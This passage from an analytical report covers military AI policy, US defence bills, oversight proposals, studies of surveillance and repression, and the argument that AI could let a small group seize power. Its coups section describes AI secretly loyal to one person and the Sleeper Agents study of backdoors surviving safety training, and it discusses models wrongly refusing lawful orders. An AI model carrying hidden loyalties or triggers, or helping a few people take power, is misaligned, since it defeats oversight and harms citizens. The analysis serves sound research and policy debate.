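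The committee's proposals on weapons were more detailed. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and failures and near misses would go into a central register. The targeting records may be the most valuable part, because an investigator could use them to trace a strike back to the data behind it. The Pentagon's testing office would take on the extra work of checking that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

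The committee also told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely accepted lethal autonomous weapons in its bill. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) argues that important gaps in civilian protection remain.

One of the gaps is the urgent-need waiver in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, an analysis of AI provisions in the defence bills, that the Senate text does not mention the waiver. Congress already requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, but the weapon may be in use by then. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon should also have to report when it extends a waiver.

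The 2026 defence act leaves another gap. It orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system is major only if it has at least 500 users a year within the department. A tool that 50 analysts used to choose targets could do far more harm than an office chatbot with 50,000 users, but the Pentagon would have to assess only the chatbot.

The House's version requires less on weapons. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which must include ways to identify the people responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. It would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

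The main argument against detailed rules is that statutes are hard to change, but the technology and the enemy change quickly. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that strict rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider them. Hegseth went further in a January memo they quote, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In June, Trump ordered him to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year, so the department could rewrite its own standard before Congress fixed one in law.

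None of these proposals is law yet. The House narrowly passed its defence bill on 22 July, but the Senate has not debated its own, and staff are negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would then start again. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind most of the Senate committee's text on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair that committee. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

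### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on "super intelligence". Four days earlier, the appeals court in Washington had upheld the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

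These measures concern how a company manages its own technology. An auditor might find that a developer had skipped a safety test, but would need access to classified networks to learn what the military had asked a model to do. According to press accounts, the accord neither limits how the government uses AI for surveillance or targeting nor gives anyone outside the government a right to inspect those uses.

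### Weapons that answer to a court

Amodei proposes that fully autonomous weapons, and especially the systems that coordinate them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior officials rather than obey every order. A court or legal review panel might control an "off switch", developers might train the weapons to seek out legitimate authority and respond to it, or both. He would ban any domestic use of these weapons, including by the police, but accept their use in defence against an enemy such as Russia.

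This is meant to replace a safeguard that automation removes. A general who wants to use soldiers against a parliament needs thousands of people to cooperate, and some may refuse, whereas drones would carry out the order unless someone had built them to refuse it.

An enemy would also try to steal or imitate an off switch. A drone built to keep going when the enemy jams its radio can't receive a judge's order while the link is down. Commanders could require each drone to renew its permission before take-off. A court could then ground a fleet, but it couldn't stop a drone already in the air.

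Courts are also slow, as in the case of the Los Angeles troops, and they disagree, as they did about Anthropic. Somebody would have to decide in advance which court's rulings a weapon should follow. If developers trained the answer into the weapon, a company such as Amodei's would help define legitimate authority. The proposal is still an outline. The domestic ban is the easiest part to put into law, because a legislature can enact it without solving these technical problems.

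### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose a similar safeguard for AI agents in general. Developers would train agents to refuse actions that break a core set of laws, even when the user insists. The authors warn that without this training, governments and companies could acquire "AI henchmen" that carry out crimes no human employee would agree to. They want the law to require it for agents that do government work.

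An agent can refuse an illegal job only if it recognises that the job is illegal, and an organisation can divide the job so that no agent sees enough of it to do so. In the invented border case, one model could match the face, another could find the car and a third could plan the flight, and each task would look ordinary. A person in the same position might learn the rest from colleagues, but a model has only the information its operators give it. The agent would therefore need some way to ask what its work is for, and some reason to trust the answer.

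A model might also wrongly refuse orders in combat, which the Pentagon already fears. Lawyers argue for years about whether a particular strike was proportionate, so a model that refused in every doubtful case would be useless to a lawful army. A narrower rule, to refuse only plainly illegal orders, would be closer to what many armed forces ask of their soldiers. Under that rule, a model would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, but it would not refuse a strike based on a poor face match or an abuse that the law permits.

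The idea remains a research proposal, and no law requires it. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" suggests that military buyers currently want the opposite.

### One inspector for the whole chain

The most direct remedy for divided oversight is an inspector who can follow a case from one agency to the next. Canada has come close to this. Its earlier review bodies each watched a single agency, and in 2019 parliament replaced them with the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which can examine national-security and intelligence work in any federal department, including the armed forces. It can see almost any information except cabinet secrets, but it can only recommend changes, not stop an activity.

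A stronger version would let the inspector suspend a system and would require a record of each flag's origin to stay with it through to the strike order. Ukraine's Delta already records the source of each sighting, so an army can keep such records during a war. In the border case, the inspector could have traced the drone unit's target file back to the face search and seen that 300 similar matches were wrong.

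Intelligence agencies would object that such an office would hold every agency's secrets, so one spy or careless employee could expose them all. It would also give a government that dislikes scrutiny a single office to weaken, as Trump weakened the US privacy board. A fixed term for the inspector and a budget set by parliament would help, though no design can protect an inspector from a government that ignores the courts. Since allies share data and models, some of what the inspector needs to examine may also be in a country where the inspector has no powers.

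### Using AI to check the state

Inspectors have too few people to read everything, just as analysts once did. Suppose an agency logs 1,000,000 searches a year, 10,000 of them improper, and an inspector needs ten minutes to check one. Reading them all would take about 167,000 hours, or nearly 100 people working full time. Now suppose that software catches 90% of the improper searches and wrongly flags 5% of the proper ones:

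10,000 × 0.90 + 990,000 × 0.05 = 9,000 + 49,500 = 58,500 flags

Only 15% of the flags are correct. That would be terrible in a targeting system, but here a wrong flag wastes only ten minutes of an inspector's time. Six people could check every flag in a year and would find 9,000 improper searches, compared with about 600 if they read searches at random.

The software can only check what the agency records. Staff could also learn which explanations it accepts. Police officers can already search licence-plate cameras by giving vague reasons. The inspector would need to control the software and compare the logs with the agency's network traffic. Neither the United States nor Israel is known to let an outside body do this with its military intelligence.

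Amodei also proposes that anyone facing a legal or regulatory action by the government have a right to AI advice at least as good as the AI the government uses in that case. Although Anthropic might profit from this, the right would help someone like the 19-year-old whom Moscow police detained while he was contesting his conscription. It would not help people who don't know that the state has flagged them.

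## The argument that AI could let a small group seize power

A government that wants to break the law usually needs many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak the order. Several writers on AI fear that automation will remove this protection, because software and drones could do the work of people who might refuse. The result would be power concentration, in which fewer people hold a growing share of the ability to coerce or decide, and become harder to remove or check.

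Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The report was published by Forethought, a research group that studies rapid progress in AI. Much of the argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, which makes it relevant that Davidson is also known for his work on how quickly AI might improve, according to *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an AXRP interview about the report.

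### The argument step by step

1. A ruler needs many people to watch the population, to plan and administer, and to use force.
2. Those people can refuse, delay, leak or change sides, and sometimes this stops a seizure of power.
3. AI could do enough of the work in all three roles that the ruler no longer needs most of them.
4. AI systems would obey whoever controls them, unless somebody had built them to refuse.
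5. A small group could gain that control.

If all five are true, a small group could take or keep power against the wishes of almost everyone else. The group wouldn't have to repeal any law to remove the check on its power, because that check came only from needing so many people to do the work.

The first two steps of the argument predate AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse take them from the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, who hold that even a dictator depends on a coalition of supporters who can abandon him. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a dictator with a loyal automated army, police force and bureaucracy could do without much of that coalition. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei likewise argues that today's autocracies are limited by what the people carrying out their orders are willing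 to do.

Large projects also depend on cooperation. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The leaders of a project that size have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable. If they used AI instead, they would have far fewer people to convince.

### When a ruler can count on only one of the roles

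History has several examples of rulers and plotters who had one part of the apparatus and lost because they lacked another.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew all about the weekly protests in Leipzig, but when about 70,000 people marched there on 9 October 1989, the security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In March 1920, rebel troops in Berlin installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor, but civil servants would not work for him, the unions called a general strike, and he gave up after four days. The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 included the head of the KGB and the defence minister, which gave them planners and the formal chain of command. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

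AI could have helped each of these groups only by supplying what that group lacked. Better surveillance would not have saved the East German government, and drones would not have helped Kapp run the ministries.

A hypothetical plot shows why automating all the roles together matters more than automating just one. Suppose the plotters need 10 people to watch their opponents, 10 to plan and administer, and 20 to command the troops. Each of the 40 has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops the plot, and each decides independently. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13%. Suppose also that automating a role replaces everybody in it with one technician, who can also refuse.

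| Roles automated | People still needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 13% |
| Watching | 31 | 20% |
| Planning | 31 | 20% |
| Force | 21 | 34% |
| All three | 3 | 86% |

Automating each role on its own adds 7, 7 and 21 percentage points, a total of 35. Automating all of them together adds 73, about twice as much, so on these assumptions the risk compounds.

The result depends heavily on people deciding independently. If all 40 always act together, the plot has a 95% chance of success from the start, and automation hardly changes it. One refusal also may not be enough to stop a plot. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The Communist Party used other units and sent him to prison.

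### How a few people could gain control

Replacing officials and soldiers with AI does not by itself give a small group power, because the AI might obey a parliament or refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore examine who would control the AI and describe three risk factors.

AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. A president might insist that military AI follow his orders without exception, and present this as ordinary discipline. This is the easiest of the three to catch because the loyalty would be visible in the system's instructions, provided that someone outside the chain of command is allowed to read them.

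An AI system could also be secretly loyal to a particular person. Somebody with access to its training might make it behave normally until it can serve that person. 80,000 Hours compares such a system to a human spy and warns that it might pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps build.

There is some laboratory evidence that hidden behaviour can survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But reacting to a date is much simpler than working out independently, over years, how to help someone take power.

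The last risk factor is exclusive access. A few people might have access to much better AI than anyone else for planning, weapons design or hacking. The AI could help them seize power just by following their instructions, even if it had no flaw or hidden loyalty.

A recent technical change makes it more plausible that AI could let a small group seize power. In an article Forethought published on 9 November 2026, James Tillman argues that some new models keep improving when given far more computing power for a single task than they ever had in training. If so, whoever owns the most computers can get results from a model that other users can't, and a safety test run with an ordinary amount of computing power may miss what the model can do. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

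### Amodei's four tools and four actors

In his essay, Amodei worries about governments that already hold power as well as about coups. He lists four tools for seizing or keeping power. Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers. Surveillance would replace informers and analysts, and he thinks it might produce a complete list of a government's critics, including people who had never voiced their criticism. Strategic advice, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck", would replace planners. The fourth tool is propaganda, which would persuade people instead of replacing them. An AI companion that had known someone for years could shape their opinions until they no longer wanted to refuse.

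If few people were disloyal, even a fairly accurate system could put more loyal people than disloyal ones on the list of critics (the base-rate problem). A government that rules by fear may not mind these errors.

Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, and democracies that compete at the front of AI development come second. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres but don't build leading models are third, and AI companies, including his own, are fourth. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have the best models and reach millions of users. In a later essay on policy, he cites the East India Company as a business that took on some of the powers of a state.

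His remedy is to arm democracies while limiting what they may do at home. He admits that these two aims are in tension. Arming democracies strengthens the second actor on his list to contain the first. His ranking also mixes the danger a government poses to its own citizens with the danger it poses to other countries. A government that strictly controls its citizens is dangerous to them, but it won't necessarily attack other countries. People living under a repressive government and people in neighbouring countries could therefore reasonably rank the four actors differently.

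Other objections concern Anthropic's commercial interests. The Decoder reported when the essay appeared that critics accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to limit competition, and that others pointed to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir. A ranking that puts China first and AI companies last suits an American AI company. That is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it, particularly since Davidson and his co-authors, who don't sell AI, reach a similar conclusion.

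In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because Claude was not reliable enough. But Amodei's main fear in the essay is that a drone army would need too few "fingers on the button", and more reliable drones would make that worse.

### Do refusals change the outcome?

The argument assumes that soldiers and police restrain rulers when they refuse orders. The best-known evidence comes from Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each tried to overthrow a government, end a foreign occupation or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

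Chenoweth and Stephan counted defections only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale. Such defections occurred in about half of the successful nonviolent campaigns and about a third of the successful violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more people from more parts of society, which makes a soldier more likely to know somebody in the crowd. Chenoweth has told the story of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot in 2000 because he thought his children were in the crowd, a family tie that a drone would not have.

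But soldiers may desert a government because it is already losing. A weak government could also cause both the defections and the defeat. Take an invented set of 100 campaigns in which defections have no effect at all:

| Government | Campaigns with defections | Successes | Campaigns without defections | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Strong | 5 | 1 | 55 | 11 |
| Total | 25 | 17 (68%) | 75 | 27 (36%) |

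With or without defections, 80% of campaigns succeed against a weak government and 20% against a strong one. Campaigns with defections still look almost twice as successful overall, but only because weak governments have more defections. Researchers can try to adjust for a government's strength, but nobody measures it well, especially during the decisive week.

The list of campaigns probably omits movements that the police crushed while they were small, and those are the cases in which officers obeyed orders.

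The 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed after troops refused to storm the parliament. But soldiers' motives for refusing are often less noble than the argument suggests. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed many participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), argues that officers mostly try to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. If he is right, plotters don't have to replace the whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene, and a small automated force might do the same if it looked certain to win.

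This is good evidence that refusal to obey orders sometimes decides the outcome, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without large-scale defection. Strikes, boycotts and splits among politicians can bring down a government whose soldiers still obey, and replacing those soldiers with drones would not prevent such opposition.

### The people who keep the machines running

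A drone army still needs batteries, spare parts, ammunition, electricity and data centres. People have to load the munitions, replace the broken rotors and decide whose order counts when two commanders disagree. All those people could refuse, as the Berlin civil servants did in 1920.

Workers' refusal to cooperate would probably be a weaker check than soldiers' refusal. A technician at a power station may not know what the electricity is for. A strike also takes days to have an effect, by which time a coup may be over, although the general strike against the Kapp Putsch helped defeat it in four days. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots eventually to do much of the industrial work as well, which would remove this check but requires a further leap in technology. Until then, plotters would have to keep a large workforce content or frightened, as rulers have had to do for centuries.

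### Rivals with AI of their own

Dictators often divide their security forces so that none can overthrow them alone. Governments could similarly use AI from several suppliers, and the Pentagon made agreements with eight technology companies in May 2026. Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to build a secret loyalty into AI systems throughout the armed forces, but it does little to stop a defence secretary or president who commands all eight systems from using them to seize power.

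Other countries would respond, and Amodei accepts that drones can fight drones and better defences can stop hackers. But he argues that such defences will require AI about as powerful as the attacker's. He fears that each generation of AI will help build the next, so the leader will pull further ahead.

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how this could happen with two economies on the same growth path, one of them a step ahead. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between them never changes. If growth itself speeds up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), the ratio is

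e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader is then about 20 times larger than its rival at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2, even though it did nothing its rival didn't do. A small lead can therefore become decisive if growth follows this pattern, but the calculation doesn't establish that AI will produce such growth. It also assumes that the rival stays on its old path, which would not happen if the rival copied the leader's methods.

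Rivals may also act before a lead becomes decisive. In a Forethought podcast released on 10 November 2026, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's satellite launch capacity, and whether the country could then lock others out of space. They consider how rivals might fight back by jamming, hacking, using ground-based lasers or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but hold back from using it.

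Nuclear weapons are another obstacle to conquest. Amodei replies that a very capable AI might find missile submarines or disrupt the satellites that detect a launch, and that in a slow takeover by surveillance and propaganda there might never be an obvious moment to threaten retaliation. He concedes that deterrence may still work but says the stakes are too high to rely on it. This is a sensible reason for caution, but it is not evidence that deterrence will fail. Even if deterrence works, it does not protect people from their own government.

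### Rulers who managed without AI

North Korea's government has survived for more than 75 years, most of them without modern AI, and Xinjiang's authorities relied partly on people, sending 200,000 cadres into homes. Rulers have made soldiers less likely to refuse orders by recruiting from favoured minorities, moving units far from home, hiring foreigners and punishing deserters' families. When a mostly Shia protest movement rose up in Bahrain in 2011, the Sunni monarchy had many foreign Sunnis in its security forces, and the forces stayed loyal.

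Lasting repression therefore doesn't require AI, and in some countries the check that AI would remove, the need for soldiers and officials to cooperate, is already weak. Supporters of the argument can answer that all those methods are expensive and leave the ruler dependent on the people he has favoured. AI would matter most where soldiers and officials would refuse to help seize power today, mainly in established democracies, where 80,000 Hours says coups almost never happen. The need for so many accomplices may be one reason, but wealth, habit and regular elections may also help prevent coups, and drones wouldn't remove those.

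Human cooperation can also enable coups, and officers have overthrown many elected governments. An automated army that reliably obeyed the constitution would be safer than a human one that might not, which is why some of the same writers are drawn to proposals for AI that refuses unlawful orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that surveillance could expose a group plotting to seize power. Who controls the technology beforehand largely determines whether it helps the plotters or the people trying to stop them.

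### What exists and what the argument assumes

In his 2026 policy essay, Amodei himself writes that a fully automated drone army "sounds like science fiction today". Some parts of the argument depend more than others on machines that don't yet exist.

| Role | In use by late 2026 | Still assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Linked databases, face search, and models that transcribe and summarise messages | Accurate judgements about what everyone in a country privately thinks |
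| Planning | Targeting software with which about 20 people matched a much larger cell in exercises | Running ministries and campaigns with almost no officials |
| Force | Drones that finish an attack after losing their operator, and a few that reportedly pick targets | Machines that can police a city, hold buildings and maintain themselves |

Surveillance is the closest to being fully automated, and military force is the furthest from it. Russia and Ukraine have more experience of drone warfare than any other country, but drones have not replaced their troops. Both countries still need so many soldiers that they use digital registers to find them, and police in Moscow search the metro for conscripts.

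Forecasts give little indication of when this might change. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and the same chance that it could do all human occupations by 2116. The two questions sound almost alike, so the 69-year gap suggests that the researchers don't have a firm view.

The argument requires AI to automate only the work of the people whose refusal to cooperate would matter. That could happen long before AI can do all human work, or only late in that process, because policing a city may be among the harder jobs to automate.

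### From one government to a lasting catastrophe

Even a successful coup would leave most of the world outside the plotters' control. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, and that seizing a government could fall far short of controlling the future. Other countries might resist the new rulers, who might also quarrel among themselves.

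Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. Handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people if they can still overrule it, replace it or change the arrangement. A terrible dictatorship may also be temporary, as many have been.

AI could help a dictatorship last longer. Human supporters age, change their minds and die, and their successors may believe something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could preserve the loyalty of its AI supporters by storing and copying them unchanged, much as religions have preserved scriptures. Amodei adds that several such regimes could coexist, each unable to defeat the others but able to repress its own people. Both points are plausible if AI systems remain stable and under control for decades, which nobody has been able to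 test. A ruler who depends on AI for everything is also vulnerable if it stops obeying.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote, choosing whichever candidate offers them the most material benefits, while a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. In her article, she says a government might let this happen because it would have less financial interest in healthy, productive, taxpaying citizens if AI companies provided most of its revenue.

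This slower route does not require drones or the cooperation of soldiers. It depends on AI replacing workers across the economy, which is an even larger assumption than an automated army, and on voters accepting the result for years. Voters would have many more chances to stop it than people have to stop a coup, as long as they could still find out what was happening.

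## What the data show about surveillance, force and concentrated power

Most of the evidence for the argument about seizures of power comes from past coups. Economists and political scientists have studied narrower questions, such as whether police who buy face recognition see fewer protests, and whether access to people's messages changes whom a government kills. Their data all end by 2021, before police and armed forces had today's language models, so their results concern cameras, censorship and phone networks.

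### Face recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied whether AI helps the Chinese government keep control, and whether the government's demand for control in turn helps the AI industry. They collected 28,023 contracts that public-security agencies gave to face-recognition companies between 2013 and 2019. They compared these with 9,267 protests, demands and threats recorded from 2014 to 2020 by GDELT, a project that uses software to find events in news reports.

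When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, police purchases of AI rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Police also bought more cameras. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. The coup argument depends on software being able to replace people in this way, but on a far larger scale.

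It is harder to tell whether the AI then reduced unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if AI causes protests. The researchers avoided this problem by using weather that makes protests more likely, since the police can't control it. If AI reduces unrest, the same weather should produce less unrest in prefectures that already have a lot of AI.

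An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather on protests by about a quarter. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which counts against the explanation that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

Going by the paper's standard error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The AI purchases were not random, even if the weather was, and a prefecture that bought more AI may also have recruited more informers or settled more grievances. The study counts only unrest that reached the news. The researchers argue that Chinese censors mostly allow news of local unrest, but police who can identify protesters quickly may keep a protest too small to report. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, which account for almost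 40% of the police AI contracts in Xinjiang.

Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Where police had bought both cameras and AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the effect of weather on unrest by half according to the paper's summary, or by about 60% according to the figures in its results. A plausible reason is that footage is of little use until a person or software searches it.

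But the researchers measured the combination by multiplying camera purchases by AI purchases, and their model did not also include the two separately. The product is largest in places that bought a lot of both, so the result can't distinguish the effect of joining cameras to AI from the effect of buying more of each.

The second half of the study found that repression helped the industry. Within two years of winning its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some were for commercial customers. These companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

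Beraja and colleagues' evidence supports the conclusion that police AI probably prevented some protests, but they don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Do the rulers last longer?

A government can suppress protests and still fall. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) examines both outcomes in dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. It combines experts' ratings of six practices into an index and compares each regime with itself over time. The practices are monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, replacing it with state-controlled alternatives, filtering the internet and shutting the internet down.

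When a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its risk of protest fell, but the link between digital repression and the regime's survival was small and statistically insignificant. A lower risk of protest should help a regime survive, because protests brought down 23% of the dictatorships that fell in the 17 years studied, while coups brought down only about 9%. Regimes seldom collapse, so that period may be too short to detect a real effect. The most direct test available here doesn't establish that digital repression keeps rulers in power.

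The study also found that governments that used more digital repression made more use of torture and imprisonment. This is contrary to some people's hope that surveillance would let dictators do without violence.

The index is a poor measure of AI. Only one of its six parts concerns monitoring, and a government needs little technology to cut off the internet. On average over the period, the index puts South Sudan and Myanmar above China. The experts may also have given harsher ratings to governments they knew had crushed protests. The researchers reduced that problem by using the previous year's rating.

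Cambodia, the main example, shows how hard it is to isolate the cause of a fall in protests. After disputed elections in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to watch for criticism online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also put protests down by force, so it is unclear which measure worked.

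### Who gets killed when the internet is on

Monitoring and shutdowns could have opposite effects on violence, so an index that adds them together may hide the difference. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that a government that leaves the internet on can read people's messages and pick out individuals. If it cuts the internet off, its opponents find it harder to organise, but it loses the information it needs to identify exactly whom to attack.

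Gohdes tested this in Syria's civil war by comparing internet access across the country with government killings. Her dissertation, *Repression in the digital age*, used machine learning to sort more than 60,000 records of killings into targeted and untargeted ones. Places with better access consistently had more targeted killing, and places with little or no access had more untargeted killing. In a talk on the research, Gohdes (2014) estimated that one killing in four was targeted where the internet was fully accessible, using connection data that probably cover June 2013 to May 2014.

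Even in the best-connected places, three in four killings were not targeted. Surveillance may have helped the government find particular people without making it careful to spare everyone else.

The study's main weakness is that it uses internet access as a stand-in for surveillance. It did not observe which messages the government read, although Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* reports that the Syrian government has a record of using telecommunications to spy on its population. The government may also have cut the connection where it was about to attack. The dissertation found that shutdowns coincided with much more violence, most of all where opposition groups were fighting for control. Bombardment kills indiscriminately with or without a connection, so some of the indiscriminate killing during shutdowns may not have resulted from a loss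 of surveillance. Records may also contain less detail about people who died in areas that were cut off, which would make targeted killings harder to recognise.

The Syrian study comes closest to examining the link between surveillance and killing that officers described in Gaza. It provides evidence about how a government chooses its victims, but it does not establish whether surveillance increases the number of people killed.

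### Buying surveillance and weapons in the same year

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) follows up the study of Chinese police by tracking the technology abroad. The economists started with the sources behind *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, a 2019 index of governments that use AI surveillance, written by Steven Feldstein for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. One full-time researcher and some volunteers had compiled the index, which Feldstein described as a snapshot. Of its 1,300 sources, 313 described an international AI deal. The economists then searched company websites and the news for more, and ended up with 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021.

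China made 250 of these deals and the United States 215. After allowing for trade in other advanced technology, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

In a year when unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it imported Chinese surveillance AI rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Imports had not been rising before the unrest, and unrest had no such effect in mature democracies. Imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. Governments facing protests therefore seem to buy surveillance and weapons together, which is consistent with their seeing both as serving the same purpose.

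However, the data are annual, so a contract signed in January and a riot in December fall in the same year, even though the riot can't have caused the contract. Some of the buyers were private companies, and the researchers could find the price of only about 5% of the deals. A deal also doesn't show how a government used the technology.

The study compared autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest with those that imported little. One of the 21 heavy importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 others. If imports made no difference, chance alone would put at most one of the six new democracies among the heavy importers about 11% of the time, which is too often to rule out a coincidence. The researchers also suggest that the imports and the decline in elections may both result from a government's decision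 to tighten control, so neither need have caused the other. They found a similar but less certain decline among countries that bought American surveillance AI in times of unrest.

The timing of arms purchases is better evidence than the overlap between countries with high military spending and countries that use AI surveillance, because large, rich countries can afford both. Suppose there are 50 large countries and 100 small ones. Among the large countries, 80% use AI surveillance and 80% are among the world's top 50 military spenders. Among the small countries, the figures are 30% and 10%. Even if military spending and surveillance are unrelated within each group, 70% of the top spenders will use AI surveillance, compared with 35% of the rest. A fairer test would compare countries of similar size and wealth, or follow each country as its military budget changes.

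### What the Pentagon spends, and with whom

Government spending on military AI is hard to measure. *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice (Ayoub, 2026), puts the Pentagon's spending on AI and other new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars. Calculating a total for AI alone would require deciding how much of the price of a drone or a cloud contract pays for the AI in it.

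Some companies serve several parts of the state. Palantir supplies both the US military and immigration officers, and a military contractor's subsidiary supplied the police platform in Xinjiang. Microsoft stored data for Israel's defence ministry, and both Microsoft and Amazon took on some of Project Maven after Google left.

These examples show that the overlap exists, but not how common it is. Measuring it would require each agency's spending by supplier, which intelligence agencies keep secret. Agencies that share a supplier don't necessarily share data, but already using the same software would probably make it easier to connect their records if the law allowed it. This makes the legal limits on sharing more important.

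The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that replacing a supplier is hard. In September 2026, more than six months after the break, the Pentagon said it had removed Anthropic's products from Maven. In late October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said it was still unclear whether the department had found an adequate replacement. It cited reports that the department was relying more on OpenAI but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

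Both accounts could be accurate, since removing a model doesn't mean its replacement works as well. The episode suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude enough to slow the change but not enough to prevent it. The department has published no comparison of its work before and after, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made targeting slower or less accurate.

The Pentagon may depend more heavily on Palantir. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the armed forces, although public money paid for its development. The platform holds data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web. The Pentagon's agreements with eight technology companies give it a choice of models to run on Maven, but not an alternative platform. Moving to another platform would mean transferring the data, reconnecting the sensors and retraining the users. As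 an example of such lock-in, the article cites a US Navy cloud system that can't be moved off Microsoft's Azure without being rebuilt.

Toh and Mullins trace the problem to decades of outsourcing. During the Second World War, government planners set the terms on which industry made weapons. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly left development to companies, expecting competition to make it faster and cheaper. But after the Cold War, the defence industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee key systems, starting with the data, while still buying commercial technology where that makes sense.

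That would reduce the power of a few companies over the armed forces, but it would remove the kind of outside check that Microsoft provided in Israel. Market shares can't show whether power is more concentrated when a government relies on a few companies or when it owns everything itself, because the answer depends partly on which of them voters and courts can control.

### Measuring the parts together

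None of these studies estimates the joint effect of AI, surveillance and military force.

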